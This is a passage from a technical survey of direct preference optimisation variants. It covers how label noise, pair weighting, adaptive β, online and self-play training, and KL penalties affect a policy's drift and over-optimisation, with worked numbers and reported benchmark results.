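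Hybrid-DPO also depends on accurate labels. Yuan and colleagues caution that when a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, clipping may amplify the error. If the label in the example with margins of -3 and -1 were wrong, Hybrid-DPO would push the policy towards the worse response with about six times DPO's weight.

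## How do the choice and weighting of preference pairs affect drift?

DPO uses one β for the whole dataset, and each pair records only which response won. Suppose one pair contrasts a safe drug dose with a dangerous one, while another contrasts two accurate answers, one of them slightly better worded. Before training, both pairs have the same weight in the gradient, 0.5.

The strength of a preference would show in how many annotators share it, but most datasets hold only one label per pair.

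A mislabelled preference pair starts DPO training with a weight of 0.5, the same as a correctly labelled one. It can later receive more weight than a correct one, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the policy's implicit rewards.

### A larger margin for a larger difference

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add a required margin to the DPO loss that depends on how much better the chosen response is. Their method, ODPO, uses

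loss = -log σ( β × relative margin - Δ ), with Δ = α × log(score gap).

The scores can come from human ratings or from a classifier, and α sets the strength of the offset. Setting α = 0 gives DPO. At α = 1, a pair's weight at the start of training is gap/(1 + gap):

| Score gap | Offset Δ | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | -1.61 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 |

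At β = 0.5, an offset of 1.79 means that the margin must grow by an extra 3.6 before the gradient falls to the same level. Like SimPO's γ, the offset doesn't stop the margin from growing further. When the score gap is below 1, the offset is negative and the pair has a smaller gradient than it would in DPO at the same margin.

Negative offsets matter in the main test, where GPT-2-large was trained to write positive film reviews. Negative reviews scored between 0 and 0.5, and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. The offset was therefore always negative for two reviews with the same sentiment, and between 0 and 0.69 for a positive review paired with a negative one. It did more to weaken near-ties than to strengthen clear preferences.

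Amini and colleagues trained each method at 14 values of β and plotted positive sentiment against KL from the SFT model. ODPO produced all the best trade-offs with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500 pairs. Models reached a score of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4 when the offset was the logarithm of the score gap, but needed a KL of about 1 when it was the raw gap. Raising α increased both the scores and the KL.

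In a detoxification task, ODPO nearly halved toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. The advantage shrank with 10,000 pairs. Evidence from summarisation is weaker. ODPO won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons with DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, but each figure comes from only 100 prompts.

### Adjusting β during training

Other methods change β itself. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set it for each batch:

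β = β₀ × [ 1 + α × (average implicit reward gap in the batch - running average) ].

With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a batch whose average gap is 1 above the running average gets β = 0.15, and one that is 1 below gets 0.05. The method also keeps only 80% of the pairs in each batch, favouring those whose gaps lie near the running average. An extremely large gap suggests that the model has little left to learn from the pair, while a very negative one may mean the pair is mislabelled.

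Wu and colleagues based the rule on an experiment with Anthropic's HH dialogues. In the original pairs, which they call "low gap", raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. A larger β helped when they made "high gap" pairs by replacing each rejected response with one from an SFT model. However, the rule uses the policy's own implicit rewards, which are equal for all responses at the start of training. A large gap in these rewards may therefore mean that the policy has already learned a pair, not that people would see a large difference in quality.

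With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH, DPO won 51.5% of comparisons with the chosen responses. Adjusting β raised this to 55.2%, filtering alone to 53.4%, and both together to 57.1%. Setting β separately for each pair worked badly when the data contained many high-gap pairs:

| Share of high-gap pairs | DPO | β set per pair | β set per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

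Wu and colleagues blame outliers, which receive extreme values of β. With α = 0.5, a pair whose gap is 2 below the running average would get a β of zero, and a lower gap would make β negative. Averaging over a batch makes such values much less likely.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a per-pair rule that did work. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy would rank a pair if training had used a slightly different β. The two alternatives are β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 - ε), where ε is a small constant. Training a model at each value would cost far too much, so the method approximates them from the next-token scores that DPO already computes:

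scores at the smaller β = (1 + ε) × policy scores - ε × reference scores

scores at the larger β = (1 - ε) × policy scores + ε × reference scores.

The smaller β thus moves the policy slightly further from the reference, and the larger one moves it slightly closer. ε-DPO then compares the absolute margin under all three models. The pair gets the smaller β if the margin rises steadily as β falls, and the larger one if the margin rises steadily as β grows. Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step, so small changes can accumulate. With ε = 0.01, a hundred steps in which every pair got the smaller value would cut β from 0.1 to 0.037.

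For a small ε, the test works out to the sign of

relative margin - ( KL along the chosen response - KL along the rejected response ),

where each KL is the sum, over the response's tokens, of the reverse KL between the two models' next-token distributions. If the two sums are equal, a pair with a positive relative margin gets a smaller β and one with a negative margin gets a larger β. This is roughly the opposite of β-DPO, which raises β when the implicit reward gap is wide. Lee and colleagues confirmed the contrast on HH, where the pairs that would get a larger β had smaller implicit reward gaps on average. They suspect that per-pair β-DPO failed because it gave too little weight to pairs that confused the model. But a wrongly labelled pair also looks confusing, so ε-DPO would tend to strengthen its pull.

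On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 46.4%. Earlier papers had reported 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO, and 42.8% and 43.5% for the two versions of TR-DPO. TR-DPO had a higher raw win rate than ε-DPO, at about 47% compared with 44.9%.

Lee and colleagues also plotted win rates against KL for Gemma-2-2B on HH at four values of β. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. TR-DPO drifted further than either and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL. This suggests that ε-DPO's gain comes from more than a looser constraint, although the test covered only one small model and used a reward model to judge the responses. A larger ε made both KL and the win rate rise faster during training.

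### Letting a language model set β

The policy's own margins are an indirect sign of how much a preference matters. In SP²DPO, He and colleagues ask three language models to read each pair before training and rate two things from 0 to 1: the size of the difference, and their confidence that it is real and that the label is right. They then set

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence.

A serious error with size and confidence both 0.9 gets β = 0.25. A stylistic difference with a size of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5 gets β = 0.057. The annotators also assign a category, such as safety, factuality or style, but the formula doesn't use it, so a safety error and a difference in tone with the same two ratings get the same β.

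He and colleagues intend a larger β to enforce a preference more strongly. As shown earlier, it does so only while the margin is small. For these two pairs, the gradient factors are:

| Relative margin | Gradient factor, serious error | Gradient factor, stylistic difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

At first, the pair with the serious error pulls on the policy over four times as hard as the pair with the stylistic difference. The two pull about equally at a margin of 10, and by 20 the stylistic pair pulls about eight times as hard as the other. In a long training run, the policy could therefore drift further on trivial preferences than on important ones. He et al. prove that using a separate β for each pair is not equivalent to putting a fixed weight on each pair's loss. A fixed weight would strengthen the pull of a serious error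 at every margin.

The gains were small. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback:

| Model | DPO, best of three β values | Random β per pair | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45% | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08% | 39.35% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57% | – | – | 31.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80% | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

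The default, which combines all three annotators and three versions of the instructions, beat random values but not tuned DPO. The best version beat DPO on two of the four models, but He and colleagues picked it for each model from several candidates after seeing the results. The β values tried for DPO were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, well above the values near 0.01 that worked best in some of the earlier studies. The annotators' ratings therefore carry some useful information, but so far they have mainly saved the effort of tuning β.

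### What a wrong label does

Suppose that response A is better than B and the policy has already learned this, with an implicit reward gap of 2. If the label is right, the pair's weight is σ(-2) = 0.12. If an annotator has flipped the label, the weight is σ(2) = 0.88, so the pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction about seven times as hard. When 20% of labels on such pairs are wrong, the average push is

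0.8 × 0.12 - 0.2 × 0.88 = -0.08,

which moves the policy back towards B.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this on average. Their method, rDPO, assumes that a known share q of labels is wrong and uses

loss = [ (1 - q) × DPO loss for the label - q × DPO loss for the reversed label ] / (1 - 2q).

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two losses, weighted by 1 - q and q, instead of subtracting one from the other. It treats every label as probably but not certainly right.

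Wu, Xie and colleagues propose a third approach, Dr. DPO, in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). Instead of assuming an error rate, they multiply each pair's weight by a factor proportional to

exp( -DPO loss / β′ ),

where β′ is a new constant, usually 1. Pairs that contradict the policy have a high loss, so their influence falls. For the example above, with q = 0.2 and β′ = 1, the weights are:

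| Method | Right label | Flipped label | Average push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | -0.08 |
| cDPO | -0.08 | 0.68 | -0.20 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

rDPO recovers the push of 0.12 that DPO would give with perfect labels. It does so by strengthening every pair, including the wrong ones, and relying on the right labels to outnumber them. Dr. DPO instead makes right and wrong labels push equally hard in this example.

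cDPO and rDPO affect drift very differently. cDPO's loss for a pair is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals log((1 - q)/q). At q = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this is a relative margin of about 14, so cDPO has a finite target, much like IPO. rDPO corrects the direction of training but removes a check on how far it goes. A pair's weight never falls below q/(1 - 2q), which is 0.33 here, however large its margin becomes. The loss for a pair that appears only once therefore has no lower limit, and the gradient never fades.

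Before training, every pair has the same loss, so Dr. DPO cannot distinguish right labels from wrong ones until the policy has learned from the majority of pairs. It also reduces the weight of correctly labelled pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, which may be the most useful pairs to train on.

Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a film-review dataset and trained GPT-2-large on it. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the noisy labels, DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. For a simplified class of models, they estimate that rDPO needs about 1/(1 - 2q)² times as much data as DPO does with clean labels, where q is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is 2.8 times as much data when 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are.

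Wu and colleagues compared the methods on HH with Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 as judge:

| Method | Win rate, no added errors | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 56.7% | 61.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped and β = 0.1, Dr. DPO outperformed DPO while drifting less from the reference, with a KL of 7.96 against 8.32. Oddly, though, both Dr. DPO and rDPO did better with the flipped labels than without them, so differences of a few points in this table may be noise.

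Noisy labels can keep KL low, so a low KL doesn't show that the preference data are clean. On film reviews, Wu and colleagues found that flipping 10% or 30% of labels made DPO's KL grow more slowly over an epoch and lowered its reward. Contradictory labels partly cancel out, so the policy learns less from the data and stays closer to the reference model.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which the labels correctly reflect the annotators' preferences but the eventual users have different ones. Its method trains the policy against a range of possible preference models instead of only the one inferred from the data.

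### Single ratings, ranked lists and steps

Some feedback does not come in pairs. Users may simply approve or disapprove of a response, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, this point is K, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The loss for each response is a weight minus its perceived value, as *MR-Align* (2025), a study of training for factual accuracy, also presents it:

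good response: λ_good × [ 1 - σ( β × (log-ratio - K) ) ]

bad response: λ_bad × [ 1 - σ( β × (K - log-ratio) ) ].

The two λ weights let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind than the other. A good response's log-ratio must now exceed K, the policy's average log-ratio, rather than the log-ratio of one rejected response.

KTO's loss can therefore rise when both responses become less probable, even if DPO's loss stays the same. In the earlier example, two policies have the same relative margin of 10. With K = 5, β = 0.1 and both weights equal to 1, the KTO losses on the good and bad responses add up to 0.77 for log-ratios of 5 and -5, and to 0.95 for log-ratios of -20 and -30.

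But K is not a KL penalty. If K rises while the log-ratios stay the same, the loss rises on good responses and falls on bad ones. For example, when K increases from 5 to 15, the loss on a good response with a log-ratio of 5 rises from 0.50 to 0.73, while the loss on a bad response with a log-ratio of -5 falls from 0.27 to 0.12. The overall effect depends on the mix of good and bad labels and on the log-ratio of each response.

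KTO's gradient also shrinks when a response's log-ratio is far above or far below K. If a response labelled good has a log-ratio 60 below K, its gradient is only about 1% of the maximum at β = 0.1, whereas DPO would give a pair with a margin of -60 almost full weight. KTO's smaller gradient protects it from some wrong labels, but also slows learning from correct labels that strongly contradict the policy.

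Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. With a sufficiently capable pretrained model, it worked without SFT, whereas DPO always needed SFT for its best results. These comparisons measure response quality, so they do not show whether KTO's baseline reduces drift.

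A ranked list gives more information than a pair. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a loss based on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, each picking the best of the responses that remain. A list of four responses constrains three differences between log-ratios instead of one, but it doesn't constrain their overall level. Log-ratios of 5, 0 and -5 give the same loss as -20, -25 and -30, so a longer list doesn't prevent all the responses from becoming less probable together.

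Step-level preference pairs compare individual steps rather than whole solutions. In a mathematical solution, both responses might share four correct steps and differ only in the fifth. The shared steps have the same log-ratio in both responses, so they cancel in the margin and the loss doesn't directly change their probability. When the two solutions are written separately, DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution, including any correct steps before the error. Step-level pairs avoid this, but the loss still doesn't measure KL or constrain what the policy writes after the labelled step.

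### Which data properties matter?

Weighting cannot help much if the chosen responses are poor. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a poor chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one. Promoting a poor response takes probability away from better ones, while suppressing one good response leaves many other good ones available.

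Filtered DPO (fDPO) first trains a reward model on the preference data. At the start of each epoch, the current policy writes a new response to every prompt, and the reward model scores it against the chosen response. If the new response scores higher, fDPO discards the pair. It uses the policy's responses only as a quality threshold, not as training data, and this threshold rises as the policy improves. In tests with a 160-million-parameter model, lower-quality responses hurt DPO more than RLHF, and fDPO improved on DPO when the data were of mixed quality. fDPO requires an extra reward model and some text generation.

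In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues (2025) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about weak responses, proposing that a model can learn from the difference in quality within a pair even when both responses are weak. They ran DPO on the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, using pairs whose chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The resulting model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, whose developers had used strong models to produce much better chosen responses. In another run, the chosen responses came from a small Llama model that was worse than the SFT model at grade-school mathematics, but accuracy on GSM8K still rose by 5.5 points.

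fDPO would probably discard many of these pairs, since the policy could often write a better response than the chosen one. The two studies differ in model size and data, so they don't contradict each other directly. A poor chosen response may be harmful when it differs from the rejected one in unhelpful ways, and useful when the difference points towards better answers. Next-token training on weak chosen responses would teach the model to imitate them, but DPO can push it along the direction from worse to better and beyond both.

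Drift toward responses outside the training data can also be useful. To learn to write better responses than either one in its training pairs, a model must raise the probability of responses that the pairs do not contain. This is possible because the model uses the same parameters for all responses, which is also why training can shift probability to bad ones.

The size of the gap is harder to assess because researchers measure it differently. Amini and colleagues used ratings of quality, β-DPO uses the policy's implicit rewards, and the CHES score uses the model's hidden embeddings. A pair can have a small gap on one measure and a large one on another. In the β-DPO experiment, the chosen and rejected responses in the "high gap" pairs also came from different sources, so the policy may have learned to recognise the source instead of the quality. That could help explain why DPO did so badly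 when these pairs made up 40% of the data.

The quality of the SFT data affects how much drift is desirable. Wu and colleagues added rejected responses to the SFT data for HH and then ran DPO on unchanged preference pairs. The more rejected responses they added, the smaller the best β was. A policy that starts from a worse reference has more to gain by moving away from it, so a β that suits one SFT model can keep the policy too close to the reference when the SFT model is worse.

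## Does training on the model's own new responses reduce over-optimisation?

The preference pairs described so far stay fixed during training, while the policy moves away from the model that generated them. Online DPO instead trains on new responses from the current policy. In each round, the policy generates two responses to a prompt, a labeller picks the better one, and a DPO update on that pair changes the policy before the next round.

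A round can be a single batch or a full pass through the prompts, and researchers usually call the full-pass version iterative DPO. The responses change each round. The labeller can be a fixed model or one that is retrained along the way, and the reference can remain the SFT model or become the policy from the previous round. If the reference is updated, β limits how far the policy moves in each round but no longer ties it to the SFT model.

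### Online AI feedback

Human annotators cannot label new pairs at every training step, so Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a large language model, PaLM 2-L, as the labeller in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They ran the labeller on each pair in both orders and averaged the two scores to cancel position bias. The policy was the much smaller PaLM 2-XS, and the SFT model remained the reference throughout.

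On Reddit summaries, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps. Online DPO overtook it after 4,000 steps and kept improving. At 128 pairs per batch, 3,500 steps use about 450,000 pairs, so the offline run had probably trained on each pair several times, while the online run kept receiving new ones.

The online model still did better when Guo and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each method, so repetition does not explain the whole difference. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries in 63.7% of comparisons and the offline model's in 7.7%, and the rest were ties. Online versions of IPO and SLiC beat their offline versions by similar margins.

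The two methods also had different labels, however. Offline DPO learned from human preferences and online DPO from those of PaLM 2-L. Smaller labellers gave much worse results, with Gemini Pro as judge:

| Labeller | Online DPO's win rate against SFT | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% |

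When the labeller was no larger than the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO, although human raters scored the two almost equally. New responses therefore helped much more when the labels were good. In another test, Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with a fixed reward model, and the resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the original online DPO model.

A choice between two responses also doesn't show how much better one of them is. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked the labeller for reward scores instead and used them to weight supervised fine-tuning. Their method outperformed online AI feedback with binary choices.

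### Self-play

Self-play methods train a model against its own earlier version. In SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced, no labeller is needed. The chosen response always comes from the SFT dataset, and the rejected one always comes from the previous round's policy, which is also the reference. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with λ in place of β. Its optimum is

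new policy ∝ previous policy × (data distribution / previous policy)^(1/λ).

If a response is twice as likely in the dataset as under the previous policy, λ = 1 doubles its probability and λ = 2 multiplies it by about 1.4, before normalisation. Once the policy matches the data, the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution and the optimal policy stops changing. SPIN's target is therefore the data distribution, which limits open-ended drift but also how good the model can become.

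Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model and raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the gains then shrank towards zero. Training for extra epochs on the first round's data did not match the second round's result, so the new responses contributed to the improvement.

SPPO, from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, does use a labeller. It estimates how often each response would beat the previous policy and fits the response's log-ratio to

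η × (win rate - 0.5),

where η sets the size of the step and the log-ratio compares the new policy with the previous one. A response that wins 80% of the time has a target of 0.3η, and one that wins 20% of the time has a target of -0.3η. Unlike DPO's loss, this one detects when both responses lose probability together. But the targets restart from the latest policy each round, so they do not limit the total distance from the SFT model.

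SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 to 28.5%, using a labeller of only 0.4 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues report that models trained with iterative DPO and IPO using the same labeller tended to get worse on other benchmarks, while SPPO's gains were consistent. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's preference margin (the distance of the win rate from 0.5) is uncalibrated, and adjusts it for how similar in meaning the winning and losing responses are.

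### Online and offline training at equal KL

Online training could look better than offline training simply because it moves the policy further. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests this by comparing the two at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. It uses the IPO loss for both, on four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

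A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled all the original pairs. Offline training used these pairs directly. Online training used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's new responses. Both methods started from the same preference information, which makes this a fairer comparison than one between human and AI labels.

Online and offline IPO both over-optimised, with the win rate rising and then falling as KL grew. But online IPO generally had a higher win rate at the same KL, and its peak was higher on every dataset. Its advantage was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for offline IPO but used one fixed configuration for online IPO.

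They then tested five possible explanations.

**Online training covers many more kinds of response.** Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This barely helped, except on the chat dataset. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so the order matters. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses need to be close to what the current policy would write, but don't have to come from its latest version.

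Offline training on pairs of responses written by the final online policy produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model, even though those responses were much better than the original ones.

The online policy wrote better responses than the offline policy, even though it ranked only about half of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for the offline policy. The separate preference model did rank pairs more accurately than the offline policy, but among offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate.

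Tang and colleagues removed the contrast between responses by replacing IPO with next-token training on the better response of each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets tested, but offline training did about as well on chat. Training on shuffled online data closed most of the gap, so wider coverage is a better explanation with this loss than it was with IPO.

Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly. On two of three datasets, offline training on shuffled online data came closer to online training as the policy grew.

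Offline training improved most reliably when each pair included at least one response from the SFT model. Such pairs resemble those in the first stage of an online run. The experiments used T5 models and open datasets, and Tang and colleagues caution that stronger models could behave differently.

### Which responses must the reference cover?

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical reason for the difference. They ask how much more often a policy can give a response than the reference does. Global coverage requires

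π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C

for every policy π that the model could represent and every response y. Local coverage requires this only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is below some limit K. DPO needs global coverage for a guarantee, while RLHF needs only local coverage. In each case, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference's responses.

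RLHF needs less because its objective keeps the policy inside the KL limit. Suppose that a learned reward always lies between -R and R. Moving from the reference to another policy can then raise the average reward by at most 2R. If the new policy scores at least as well as the reference on the full objective, β times its KL cannot exceed this gain, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. The argument depends on a bounded reward, which developers can enforce by clipping, but DPO's implicit reward is unbounded.

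DPO can fail even when it learns the rewards almost perfectly. For example, the reference might assign two equally good responses a probability of 50% each and a third response zero, while a DPO policy assigns them 49%, 49% and 2%. The log-ratios of the first two responses are each -0.02, close to the correct value of zero, yet the third response makes the KL divergence infinite. A real language model never assigns a response exactly zero probability, but if the reference gave the third response a log-probability of -500, the KL divergence would still be about 9.9.

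A KL limit is not a complete safeguard either. A policy with a KL of 1 from the reference model can give 10% of its probability to a response that the reference model would produce less than twice in a million attempts. Local coverage assumes that such cases do not occur. The guarantee for χPO, described earlier, requires coverage only of the policy that χPO is compared with.

### Adding a KL penalty to offline DPO

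Song and colleagues use this result to design Hybrid Preference Optimization, which keeps DPO's fixed preference pairs and adds the missing penalty:

DPO loss + λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the policy generates new responses, and the method compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference. If a new response is more likely under the policy, the penalty's update lowers its probability in proportion to the log-ratio. The new responses need no labels, so the method avoids the labeller and reward model of online training, though it still has to generate text.

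Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries for one epoch with three random seeds, and used GPT-4 as judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | Hybrid Preference Optimization | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | Hybrid Preference Optimization | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty lowered KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, while the win rate rose. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so even the smaller DPO model had a KL of at least 0.85 per token. At that distance DPO may already have over-optimised, and a larger β might have brought some of the same benefit. Over five epochs, Hybrid Preference Optimization also stayed closer to the reference than DPO. Its win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work with a similar set-up.

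For general chat, Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after Hybrid Preference Optimization. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

### When does the loss itself penalise distance?

Online DPO has no separate KL term, but its loss can act like one. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by approximating the loss near a relative margin of zero. For DPO, the approximation is

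log 2 - (β/2) × margin + (β²/8) × margin².

The middle term rewards a larger margin for the chosen response, and the squared term pulls the margin back towards zero. The squared term's effect on the rest of the distribution depends on where the responses came from.

Suppose both responses are sampled independently from the current policy. The average gradient of log π(y) over these responses is zero, because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. Most terms in the gradient of the average squared margin therefore cancel, leaving four times the gradient of reverse KL. This KL penalty has a weight of β relative to the preference term, as in the RLHF objective.

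When the responses come from the reference model, those terms no longer cancel. One of them lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, both chosen and rejected, and it becomes stronger as forward KL grows. The lost probability moves to responses outside the data, which have no labels.

In the earlier example with two contradictory pairs, the reference gives each of three responses a probability of one third, and the policy gives them 1%, 1% and 98%. If the data contain only the first two responses, every margin is zero and so is the squared term. If the pairs are sampled from the policy, about 4% of them include the third response and one of the others, with a margin of 4.6. The squared term then pushes the third response's probability back down.

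This equivalence holds for DPO only while β times the margin is small, but it holds at any margin for IPO, whose loss is already a square. This could help explain why Tang and colleagues found that shuffled online data did not work as well for IPO. The shuffled pairs covered the same responses, but most came from an outdated version of the policy. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

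Nguyen and colleagues try to recover the penalty without generating new text. Their method, IS-DPO, uses importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to estimate an average over another. It multiplies each pair's loss by

[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] × [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

The weighting gives more influence to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. A pair with log-ratios of 5 and -5 has a weight of 1, while a pair with log-ratios of -20 and -30 has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²² and so practically no influence. A cap prevents a few pairs with very large weights from dominating the update. The best cap in the reported tests was about 2.7.

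The correction is exact only if the pairs came from the reference, the reference can produce every response the policy can, and the weights have no cap. It also cannot create responses that are missing from the data. In the three-response example, the weight of the recorded pair is about 0.0009, so training almost stops, but nothing lowers the third response's probability from 98%. Nguyen and colleagues describe this effect as implicit early stopping. They found that the average ratio between policy and reference fell during training, so fewer and fewer pairs had any influence.

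IS-DPO prevented over-optimisation in two-epoch summarisation experiments with Llama-3.2-3B. At β = 0.01, where DPO's win rate peaked early and then declined, IS-DPO's KL divergence from the reference model levelled off at about 30 and its win rate held. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO reached a higher win rate than the other methods but also a higher KL, so it does not always reduce drift. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO scored 6.3%, between DPO at 5.8% and χPO at 6.9%.

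### A smaller β in online DPO

If online training limits drift better, it might work with a smaller β. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested β in online DPO on creative writing with Qwen3 models. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and a language model trained to judge stories chose between them. A separate "gold" judge with 32 billion parameters rated the policy during training. The ratings use Elo, a scale on which a 400-point gap normally means the stronger side wins about 91% of the time.

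| β | Peak gold Elo | Smoothed KL value at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 357 | 0.061 |
| 0.002 | 1,122 | 0.887 |

Smaller values of β generally gave better results, and the smallest tested gave the best, although β = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. In the offline experiments described earlier, runs with a small β usually peaked early and then got worse as KL rose.

The contrast is suggestive, but it does not show that online DPO is safe at a small β. Raychev and colleagues did not run offline DPO in the same setting. Their sweep also covered only about 260 steps, and a policy with β = 0.1 may have learned more slowly, while one with β = 0.002 may not yet have begun to decline. The KL values are also unreliable as absolute measurements, because they were smoothed before export and some are negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. Raychev and colleagues therefore do not identify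 a safe level of KL or an optimal β.

### The labeller's errors

Online training moves part of the problem from the dataset to the labeller. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the pairs the preference model was trained on. This can create a feedback loop, because less accurate labels cause more drift in the wrong direction.

A labeller's accuracy on a fixed test set is not a reliable measure of this risk. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before deciding with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings. Online DPO can still over-optimise substantially. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, a policy of the same size peaked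 at 803 Elo and then fell to 501 by step 460.

The policy also learns the labeller's preferences. When Guo and colleagues instructed the labeller to prefer helpful and very short answers, average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and the quality score from human raters fell from 4.08 to 3.26. With the usual instructions, online DPO wrote much longer responses than the other methods, but human raters still scored it higher among responses of similar length.

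A gold judge may share the labeller's biases and so fail to detect over-optimisation. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. The gold judge was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model and had supplied the labels used to train the smaller judges. A larger Qwen3 model compared the two kinds of policy and chose those trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm their advantage.

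### Drift over several rounds

Errors can also pass from one round to the next through the reference. In *TPMM-DPO*, the researchers ran three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, using each round's policy as the next reference. A reward model labelled the new pairs, and the researchers flipped some labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared the answers with those of the SFT model:

| Flipped labels | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
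|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Iterative DPO | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
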